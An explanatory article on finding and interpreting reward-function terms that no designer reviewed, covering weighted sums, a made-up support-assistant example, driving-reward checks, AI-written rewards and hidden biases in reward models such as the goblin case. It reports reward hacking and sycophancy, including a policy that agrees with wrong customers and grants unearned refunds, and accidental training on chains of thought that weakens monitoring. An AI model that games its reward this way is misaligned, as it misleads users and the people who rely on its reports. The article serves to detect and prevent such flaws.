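# Inferring what a reward function's designers intended when some of its terms were never reviewed

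## What an unreviewed reward term is, and what "intended" can mean

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a rule called the reward function gives its behaviour a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system's way of choosing what to do in each situation is called its policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's trainers give the model a prompt, rate its responses according to the reward signals, and update the model to produce more of what rated well and less of what rated badly. Over many prompts, the policy moves towards whatever scores well, whether or not anyone wanted it.

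Most reward functions score more than one thing. The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + w3·f3 + ...

Each f measures one property of the behaviour, such as whether an answer is correct, and each w is a weight that sets how much that property counts. A weight and its measurement form one term of the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this form for a robot's reward, with each f measuring a feature of the route the robot takes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the same formula for language models that train against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer.

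The French company Mistral published a reward of this type for its first reasoning model. According to *Magistral* (2025), a response in the wrong format scored 0, and the verifier never checked whether it was correct. A response in the required format earned 0.1, plus 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in one language. It lost up to 0.1 for nearing or exceeding the length limit. So a correct answer of moderate length in one language scored 1.1, the same answer with stray Russian words in the reasoning scored 1.0, and a wrong answer that followed the other rules scored 0.2. Mistral's researchers give a reason for every term. For instance, they added the language bonus after early runs mixed English, Chinese and Russian.

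In any reward function that adds its terms together, a policy can make up on one term what it loses on another. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) examines this for length penalties, where the added term becomes a separate objective that a policy can exploit without doing the task any better. The paper reports that with an additive penalty, responses shortened rapidly and performance collapsed, whatever the weight. The paper promotes a rival method that multiplies the scores instead, so this result may not carry over to every task.

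The proxy reward is the reward that training uses. The intended reward would express what the designers want, and usually nobody has written it down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever the proxy ranks outputs differently than the intended reward would. Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits this difference, raising the proxy score while making the result worse by the intended reward. Terms that nobody responsible for the system ever looked at can cause such a mismatch.

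### How a term escapes review

An unreviewed term is a component of the reward, or an effect of a learned grader, that no responsible designer examined and approved for this system. A grader is any program or AI model that scores an output and so supplies part of the reward. A term that was written carefully for an earlier project can still be unreviewed in the current one.

In the simplest case, someone copies a reward file from an older project or accepts a library's default penalty, and a term stays in the code unreviewed because nothing breaks. Anyone who opens the file can read it. Review is harder when AI models write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate 7 to 20 criteria for each of 20,000 medical prompts, or 140,000 to 400,000 in total. In the version that used an explicit weighted sum, the researchers set four weights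 by hand, one for each category of criterion ("Essential" counted 1.0, "Optional" 0.3), but few teams could read that many criteria one at a time.

An unreviewed term may be perfectly good, since "unreviewed" describes what people did or failed to do, not the term's quality. On a test drawn from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations, Gunjal and colleagues found that training on machine-written criteria gave a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for human-written criteria. The model that generated the machine-written criteria could see a reference answer; without one, the score was 32.0%.

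Reviewing each term separately can also miss what the terms do together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and fuel their anger. The update included an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change in the update had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If that is right, OpenAI knew about the thumbs signal but had not examined how it would counteract the rest of the reward.

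Some reward terms are never written as code. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human judgements to produce a reward score, and it can acquire preferences that those judgements never contained. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of these preferences to the base model. Reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma favoured different values, and the inherited biases persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models while controlling for the source and quantity of data. A designer could have approved every training example without approving that difference. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another case, in which a reward for a "nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins.

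An implementation mistake can also create a term. The formula and graders may be sound, but if one grader receives text that the designers meant to keep from it, the reward can depend on that text. The known cases concern the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. If a model earns points for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several such incidents. In the latest, Anthropic reported that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. The 8% figure doesn't measure how much the exposure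 changed the models' reasoning.

### A support assistant with three terms

Take an invented case, purely as an illustration. A company trains an assistant to handle customers' support requests, with this reward:

R = 1.0·solved + 0.5·agreement with the customer + 0.3·refund granted

"Solved" is 1 if the assistant fixes the customer's problem, "agreement" is 1 if it agrees with what the customer claims, and "refund" is 1 if it grants a refund the customer has asked for. Each is otherwise 0. The designers discussed and approved "solved". The other two came from a file in an older project, and nobody on the new team examined them. The designers then tested the reward on a set of conversations, the training environment, in which the customer was always right and nobody asked for a refund.

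In those conversations the copied terms could not cause visible harm, because agreeing with a customer who is right is part of helping, and the refund term stayed at 0. The best response scored 1.5 and would also have been the best if "solved" had been the only term.

Now suppose a customer has misdiagnosed the fault and wants a refund that the company does not owe. Suppose too that correcting the customer leads to a fix 40% of the time, while agreeing never does. The four possible responses then have these expected rewards (still the illustration):

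| Response | From "solved" | From "agreement" | From "refund" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the customer, refuse the refund | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Correct the customer, grant the refund | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Agree, refuse the refund | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agree, grant the refund | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The response with the highest total never fixes anything, and both copied terms contribute to this. The refund term adds 0.3 for granting a refund, whatever else the assistant does, so it favours paying everyone who asks. The agreement term changes the ranking only when the chance of a fix is below one half. If the fault is easier and the chance of a fix is 90%, correcting the customer scores 0.9 and agreeing scores 0.5, before any refund. A tester who tried mistaken customers with easy problems would therefore see nothing wrong.

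### Four senses of "intended"

The designers may not have intended any of this, but that claim can mean several things, and each requires different work.

A claim about what the designers intended may be a claim about what they had in mind when they built the reward. They had nothing in mind for the agreement term, since they had never looked at it. The older team may have wanted a soothing tone with angry callers, but for another product. Finding out what designers had in mind is historical work, and for a copied term it tends to end quickly and settle little. In this case, the designers never considered whether to reward refunds.

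In a second sense, the designers intended whatever follows from the aims they stated. Suppose the designers in the illustration wrote in the project brief that the assistant should fix problems and give customers accurate information. Rewarding the assistant for agreeing with a mistaken customer conflicts with accuracy, so the agreement term has to be removed, at least when the customer is wrong, even though no designer ever considered this. This method requires a written aim to reason from. The brief contains nothing about money, so it doesn't settle whether granting a refund should affect the reward.

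People often use "intended" more hypothetically, to mean what the designers would have agreed to if asked. "Inverse Reward Design", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives the example of an engineer named Alice who rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She never considers that the robot might meet lava, but she would clearly have wanted it to avoid lava. The paper's method treats the written reward as evidence about such unwritten wishes. The agreement term is nearly as easy, because the designers would surely have refused to give the assistant half a point for telling customers that their wrong diagnosis is right. Their answer about refunds is much harder to predict. A support manager might like a small bonus for refunds that are due, because they keep customers loyal, while a finance officer might reject any bonus at all. The answer depends on who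 is asked and what they know about the costs at the time.

Sometimes there is no intention to recover. The designers may have had no view on refunds, stated no aim that bears on them, and been ready to go either way if asked. Someone with the authority to decide then has to do so, and should record the decision as a new one. The risk is that a reviewer will instead present their own preference as what the designers wanted all along, which gives it undeserved authority.

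These meanings are easy to confuse. Someone who says "We never meant that" is often making the hypothetical claim, even though it sounds like a report of what someone had in mind, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. In the illustration, the intent behind the agreement term has to be inferred, but the designers may well need to meet and decide what they want from the refund term.

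### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists dealt with unstated intentions long before AI researchers did. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would fix what the worker receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and some facts cannot be proved in court. Parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that most of these reasons have counterparts in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

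Their main example is a robot that earns its reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path. The reward has no term for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract has the same wording walks around the vase, because her contract also contains implied terms supplied by courts and custom. She expects that if she breaks the vase, she will have to pay for it, lose her job, or at least feel ashamed.

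The comparison with contracts suggests that a gap in a reward need not be evidence of carelessness, and that a reviewer should expect to find some. Copying an old reward file, for instance, is a way to save drafting work. The comparison also gives a precedent for attributing to people terms they never consciously considered, which the second and third meanings of "intended" require. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, whom Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite, add that paying well for what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less of other kinds of teaching. It can therefore be better to leave an easily measured outcome out of the contract. The refund term in the illustration is a candidate for omission, since refunds are easier to count than to judge for whether the company owed them.

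The comparison does not extend to enforcement. If the mover and her employer disagree about the vase, a judge can hear both sides and decide what the contract implied. In training, no one reviews the score before it is used to update the model, so the 0.5 for agreement applies exactly as written in every conversation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that penalties imposed from outside seem hard to carry over to AI.

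A trained system also does not share the mover's background of norms in the way that matters. The paper proposes building AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn and that attaches a penalty to them. Language models have since learned a good deal about human norms from their training text, but knowing a norm does not put it into the reward. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the April 2025 update was still sycophantic.

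A further difference, probably the most important one for unreviewed terms, is that the comparison is mainly about missing terms, which courts imply where a contract is silent, while the support assistant's reward function has two extra terms. If a signed contract promised the worker a bonus for every refund, a court would ordinarily enforce the promise, because the worker agreed to it and relied on it. A judge usually can't strike out a term in a signed contract, but the designers are free to delete the refund term, because nobody agreed to it and no other party relies on it. However, deleting it from the reward file after training has finished does not change the policy.

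## Listing the written terms and tracing where each came from

The work starts with a complete list of the reward's terms, because nobody can decide what to do about a term they don't know exists. One file seldom contains the whole reward. A configuration file may import a second file, call a function from a shared library and leave some settings at defaults that the library's programmers chose. Other code may then rescale the result, cap it or subtract a penalty before training uses it.

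### Making the list

A reviewer can start from the final reward that the training algorithm receives and work backwards through the code, opening every function and replacing every default with its actual value. A reviewer who starts from the reward file might miss a penalty that the training library adds later. For each term, the reviewer writes down its formula, weight, range and inputs.

A term's weight means little without the range of values the term can take. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. One reward, published with the CARLA driving simulator, gave 1 point for each metre of progress and multiplied collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, by −0.00002. Knox and colleagues estimated that a car that drove half a kilometre and then wrecked itself would score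 501 points, while a car that stayed parked would score 0. A reviewer who checked only that the reward had a collision term would have missed how small the penalty was.

How often a term applies also matters. In another reward function from the review, for crossing an intersection, the car gained 1 point for reaching the other side and lost 0.01 at every time step of 0.2 seconds. Waiting out the 20-second limit takes 100 steps, so the car loses a full point, as much as it gains for a successful crossing. The list should therefore include the length of a time step, the conditions that end an episode, and the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one described all of these thoroughly along with its reward function. For the other nine, they had to write to the authors.

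A term's inputs determine what it can respond to. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book based on runs with one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) warns that reward functions in the training library veRL often receive only the model's text and the reference answer. To score tool use, a programmer has to extract the tool calls from the text, and an extraction mistake changes the reward. Checking the inputs can also reveal that a grader receives more than it should, such as the model's private reasoning.

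Once the terms are listed, the team should log each one's contribution to the reward separately. Verma recommends keeping one record per training episode, with the total reward, the value of each component, the model's output and the version of the reward code. He had trained a search agent on a weighted sum of correctness and several measures of search behaviour. The search measures improved and the training score looked healthy, but the share of exactly correct answers fell. He also advises checking how much each term contributes, because a term whose value varies widely can dominate the sum even with a small weight. Full transcripts take up a lot of space, so he allows teams to sample them during training, but the numbers for each term are small enough to keep for every episode. If the logged contributions don't add up to the total reward, the list is missing a term.

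The reviewer then tries to find out who added each term, when, why, and what test it passed. Version control, the software in which programmers store each change to their code, records an author, a date and usually a short message. If a file was copied from an older project, the recorded author is the person who copied it, so the reviewer has to continue the search in that project. The reason may be in a bug report or in a former colleague's memory. A test that only checked that the code ran without an error is very different from an experiment in which the term improved the system's behaviour.

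### What the origin suggests about intent

Most terms are inherited defaults, forgotten fixes for real faults, learning aids, coding mistakes, convenient metrics or code written by an AI model. A term can be several of these at once, since an inherited default may have started as another team's fix.

An inherited default, one that came with a copied file or a library, is weak evidence of what the current team wants. At most it shows that nobody on the team saw it cause trouble. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) attributes much of reinforcement learning's appeal to practitioners' freedom to rescale a reward or add terms to it. Anyone who copies a reward file also copies the scaling and terms that earlier practitioners chose, usually without their reasons.

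A forgotten fix is a term that somebody added to stop the system misbehaving, but whose explanation has since been lost. It is stronger evidence of intent because it shows that somebody objected to a particular behaviour, even if the present system no longer produces it. Mistral's 0.1 bonus for answering in one language would be an example if the company had not published the reason for it. A later engineer might then have deleted the bonus as clutter and brought back the mixed-language answers.

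Learning aids, or shaping terms, reward behaviour that tends to lead to what the designers want. Knox and colleagues found them in at least 13 of the 19 driving papers, for behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. The researchers who rewarded a simulated racing car for staying near the centre of the track reported that this kept it from taking the best line. They presumably wanted a fast lap, even if the car had to leave the centre to achieve it. Some learning aids provably leave the goal unchanged, but that depends on their exact form.

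When a term contains a coding slip, such as a reversed sign or a wrong unit, its name is better evidence of what the designers intended than its formula. If a term called "late reply penalty" adds points for late replies, the designers almost certainly wanted the opposite. Other terms are convenient metrics, which measure something easy to count and close to what the designers cared about. Users' thumbs-up clicks are an example, since they are easy to collect and somewhat related to whether an answer helped. For these terms, the reviewer should ask what the metric was standing in for.

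A term with no recorded reason may still be necessary. When Verma rewarded his search agent only for how closely its answers matched the correct ones, training collapsed and the agent issued huge numbers of pointless searches. Training was stable when the reward also scored how the agent searched. These are one person's small experiments, but they show how a reviewer could break a system by deleting every term that nobody can explain. It is safer to write "reason unknown" in the list and leave the term in place until someone has measured its effect.

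### Sanity checks on published driving rewards

A reviewer can find some faults with arithmetic alone, before training anything. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks. Failing any of these four means that the reward has a fault:

- Does it contain shaping terms without a good argument that they are safe?
- Does it rank two outcomes in the opposite order from the one that people agree on?
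- Does it accept more risk than people would?
- Do trained policies exploit a loophole in it?

The other four are warnings about missing attributes, attributes that count the same thing twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

To check the ranking of outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked. They could estimate both scores for nine reward functions, and seven scored the crash higher. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but many of the gaps between scores are too wide for modest changes in those assumptions to close.

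For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the success rate at which driving scores exactly as well as staying parked. One of the two was the intersection reward, which also subtracted 10 for a collision. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway across scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, and waiting until time runs out scores −1. If p is the proportion of crossings that succeed, the indifference point is where

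−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. The reward therefore treats about five successful crossings as worth one crash, and a car that crashed at one intersection in six would break even. With the time penalty set to zero, the same equation gives ten successes per crash. A deduction of 0.01 per step, which looks negligible in the file, halves the number of safe crossings that the reward demands.

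None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans. This doesn't show that the researchers considered crashes acceptable, because a designer may keep the collision penalty low on purpose. A car that drives badly at first and is heavily penalized for each crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. A low penalty could therefore be a learning aid that somebody forgot to remove, which is another reason to find out when and why it was added.

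*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no general methods of validating driving rewards other than these eight checks. It describes them as hard to apply by hand, for example when deciding whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour anywhere in a domain as complicated as driving. That is a fair objection for loopholes, which can appear in situations nobody thought to try. It applies less to comparing a few chosen outcomes, which takes an afternoon and flagged problems in seven of nine published rewards.

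### How trial and error shapes the weights

Even a term that someone added deliberately may have a weight that nobody reasoned about. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In this process, designers try a reward, watch what the system learns, adjust the numbers and repeat.

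Booth and colleagues gave 30 people a task called Hungry Thirsty. A simulated creature lives on a grid for 200 time steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. All of them had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, though most were students. They had an hour, and the best performers could win a small bonus.

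Of the rewards participants submitted, 53% failed to express the task. The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each reward, so the failures were not caused by poor learning. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These numbers seem reasonable as a ranking of how pleasant each state is, but training adds up rewards over time, so the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, staying hungry and collecting 0.3 a step. Most participants (83%) reasoned by ranking states, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Many of the faulty rewards also passed an easier test, since 83% of all the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

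Trial and error can also overfit a reward to one learning algorithm. A designer who adjusts the weights until the current algorithm learns well is partly compensating for that algorithm's quirks, and the adjustments stay in the file when somebody changes the algorithm. When Booth and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on the same reward and counted the steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, DDQN averaged 232,055 and A2C averaged 107. Changing a single setting can also change which rewards perform best. They ranked 5,196 rewards by performance at a discount factor of 0.99 and again at 0.8, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order.

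Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The researchers counted a participant as having overfitted if a reward they had tried and rejected did much better than the submitted one on at least one of three standard algorithms. They did not rerun the rewards with each participant's own settings, so some of the 15 may have chosen poorly rather than overfitted. Hungry Thirsty is also a single toy problem with a known correct score, and most real projects have no such score.

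The study gives two reasons for caution in interpreting tuned weights. A weight may have been chosen to solve a problem that no longer exists, so the list should record which algorithm and settings the team was using when it chose the weight. The exact size of a weight is also weak evidence of how much anyone cared about the term. In the support illustration, the weights of 0.5 and 0.3 don't show that the older team valued agreement more than refunds.

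### Terms written by AI models

In some projects, no person chose the terms. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write reward code for simulated robots. GPT-4 received the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and wrote 16 candidate rewards. The system trained a policy on each and picked the best by a fixed task score. GPT-4 then received the winning reward, with statistics on how each of its terms had behaved during training, and wrote 16 more. Five rounds in each of five independent runs produced 400 candidates per task. The final rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 tasks.

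The terms in the rewards GPT-4 wrote are easy to list, because Ma and colleagues instructed it to name each component and return its value. One of their examples adds 0.5 times a rotation score and 0.3 times a distance score, and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. Finding the reason for a term is harder. A term is in the final reward because GPT-4 proposed it and the resulting policy scored well. On the tasks Ma and colleagues compared, most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that performed much better than the human rewards correlated negatively with them. A reviewer who deletes terms because they look strange could therefore delete one that works.

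In *Eureka*, people expressed what they wanted through the task description and the fixed score, so a reviewer should examine those first. The score can be incomplete, though. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and asked in words for a safer, steadier gait, which the score did not capture. GPT-4 revised the reward in response. The new policy ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it to the policy that had done best on that score.

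Later systems add checks. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a language model writes a batch of reward functions, and the system tests whether each one runs and returns output of the right shape and type. If a test fails, the model gets the error and repairs the code. These tests filter out broken programs, but the support assistant's refund term would pass them all.

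Generated rubrics raise the same problem, though they are written in plain language instead of code. *Sphinx* (2026) trains a model to review proposed code changes and rewards it for covering the items on a checklist that another model generates. The designers saw that a longer review could tick more items by chance, so they added a penalty based on length. Approving each item separately would not have revealed this flaw.

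It is unclear how often people read generated terms before training on them. Performance scores don't show whether anyone did, and human comment was optional in *Eureka*. A team with hundreds of candidates or thousands of rubrics may be tempted to have another AI model review them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested language models on judging whether code met its requirements, and found that they can report errors in correct code. More elaborate prompts could make this worse, and the models sometimes gave persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts. The paper covers code in general rather than rewards, but it suggests using an AI reviewer to choose which terms a person should read first, and leaving approval to the person.

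### Documenting the reward

A team that has traced its terms should record the results so that the next team doesn't have to repeat the work. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a standard document whose six sections cover the system's details, the intent behind what it optimises, the people and institutions it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance.

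Several of the questions are directly relevant to unreviewed terms. The designers list every metric in the reward and state where the criteria for choosing it came from. Suggested answers include GitHub repositories and toy environments. If the reward combines several terms, the designers explain how they decided on the scaling. They also describe known cases of reward hacking in the field, name any metrics they monitor but deliberately left out of the reward, and keep a changelog that gives the motive for each update. Gilbert and colleagues completed an example for BlenderBot 3, Meta's 2022 chatbot, in correspondence with its designers. One question in the example was which outputs, if any, would make Meta take the chatbot offline.

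Any such form is limited by what the people completing it know. The support assistant's designers could have completed a Reward Report in good faith and left out the agreement term, because they had never looked at it. The report should therefore be based on the code, with an entry for each term it computes.

### The support assistant's inventory

For the support assistant, still purely as an illustration, suppose that the team logs 1,000 training conversations. As before, the customer is always right and nobody asks for a refund. The inventory then looks like this:

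| | "Solved" | "Agreement" | "Refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1 if the assistant fixes the problem, otherwise 0 | 1 if it agrees with the customer's claim, otherwise 0 | 1 if it grants a refund the customer asked for, otherwise 0 |
| Weight | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Possible contribution | 0 or 1.0 | 0 or 0.5 | 0 or 0.3 |
| Inputs | Outcome of the support request | Customer's message and assistant's reply | Refund request and refund record |
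| Source | Current team | Older project's reward file | Older project's reward file |
| Recorded reason | Project brief: fix problems | None | None |
| Test | Team discussed and approved it | Code runs | Code runs |
| Likely origin | Deliberate choice | Inherited default, perhaps once a fix for arguments with callers | Inherited default, perhaps a convenient metric |
| Average logged contribution | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 (in every conversation) |

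The three averages add up to 1.25. If the average total reward in the log is also 1.25, the list is probably complete. Both copied terms lack information they need. The agreement term doesn't receive the correct diagnosis, and the refund term doesn't receive any information about whether the company owed the money, so no weight could make either term reward only the agreement or the refunds that the company would want.

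The log is less informative. The agreement term contributed 0.45 on average, but since the customer was right every time, the figure doesn't show whether the assistant has learned to recognise correct claims or to accept all of them. The refund term has had no influence on training so far, because it was 0 for every response and so favoured none of them. It still shouldn't be ignored, because it will affect training as soon as the company uses conversations in which customers ask for refunds.

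## Finding terms hidden inside learned graders

A reviewer could draw up the support assistant's inventory because programmers had written all three of its terms as code. A reward model instead learns to turn a prompt and a response into a single number, and nobody can tell what that number depends on by reading the model's millions or billions of weights. In the inventory, it would fill one column, with "learned from human preferences" in the formula row.

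### How a reward model acquires terms

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r1 − r2)

Here r1 and r2 are the reward model's scores for the two responses, and the function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

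The data shows which response won, but not why. If the better answers also tend to be longer, the reward model can match the choices more closely by adding points for length, and it will still add them when the extra words are padding. Length then acts as a term with its own weight, although no file lists it. Agreement with the user, a confident tone and frequent paragraph breaks can become terms in the same way. Other terms come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* exposes some of these by scoring every token in the model's vocabulary as a response to a prompt, then examining the highest and lowest scorers.

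Researchers have known about length bias for years, but it persists. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top scorer on the RewardBench2 benchmark. For each school maths problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). Padding doesn't change whether an answer is correct, so it shouldn't change how often a reward model scores the correct answer above the wrong one, but it did for all five. The oldest model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and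 apparently overcorrected. A reviewer therefore can't assume whether a hidden term, such as one for length, raises or lowers the score.

Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without this phrase than with it, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer had it. Designers who wanted an assistant to admit doubt would be training it not to if they used these models.

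Some of these terms are easier to isolate than others. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over padded answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and treated the difference as the direction that represents length. Removing that direction greatly reduced the length bias without much effect on general accuracy. The same technique worked for hedging and for an answer's position in a list, but it had limited success with sycophancy and sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models. The last two biases seem to depend on context and to overlap with real signs of quality.

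Training a policy on a reward model magnifies whatever terms the reward model contains. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured Llama-3.1-8B before and after ordinary reinforcement learning on learned reward models. Its sycophancy rate rose from 34.1% to 67.6% on a test of whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees. Its helpfulness score also rose, from 44.8 to 79.2, so a team that watched only helpfulness would have thought the training had succeeded. In a separate experiment, its average response grew from 142 to 341 tokens.

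### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's account of the goblins, published in April 2026, shows how a developer traced a hidden term in a commercial product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

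The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose at the time. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT. This alone did not show that the reward was responsible, because Nerdy's prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which could produce some goblins by itself.

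To test the reward, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare model outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher. It did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) correctly gives this figure as a share of datasets, not of outputs. A dataset counts towards the 76.2% however small the increase in score, and OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the increases.

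Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks both invite goblins and earn high scores, but the outputs may still differ in other ways. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the designers wanted to reward playfulness. Replacing only the creature with a duller word and scoring the answer again would show whether the grader rewards the creature itself or the playfulness around it. The type of grader is also unclear. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the scores to rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI describes only a reward signal for the personality. In either case, the designers approved a reward for one style without knowing that it also rewarded creatures.

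The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI attributes this partly to reinforcement learning, which doesn't confine a learned habit to the conditions in which it was rewarded, and partly to a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earned high scores mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. Developers then reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and this strengthened the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

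OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause, so it mentioned creatures even more than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were, as Mother Jones quotes it, "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. The instruction suppresses the words without undoing what the model learned. Because OpenAI changed the reward, the data and the product together, we can't tell from its account how much each change contributed.

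The audit also depended on someone suspecting the right words. A researcher had noticed mentions of goblins, which are easier to spot than, for example, a slight increase in willingness to discuss crimes.

### Obj-Disco: describing the reward in plain language

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, propose a method called Obj-Disco that doesn't require a suspect. It assumes that a weighted sum of a few objectives, each stated in plain language, can approximate the reward model's score:

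reward ≈ w1·(objective 1) + w2·(objective 2) + ...

The method then builds this sum one objective at a time.

The method starts from checkpoints, which are copies of the policy that developers save during training. Chen and colleagues used five checkpoints, from step 0 to step 500, in most of their experiments with existing reward models. Each checkpoint answers the same prompts, so each prompt yields a series of responses that shows how the policy changed. A language model, called the proposer, receives three of these series at a time and suggests two objectives that training seems to encourage, such as "increase response length and verbosity". Another language model scores every response on each suggested objective.

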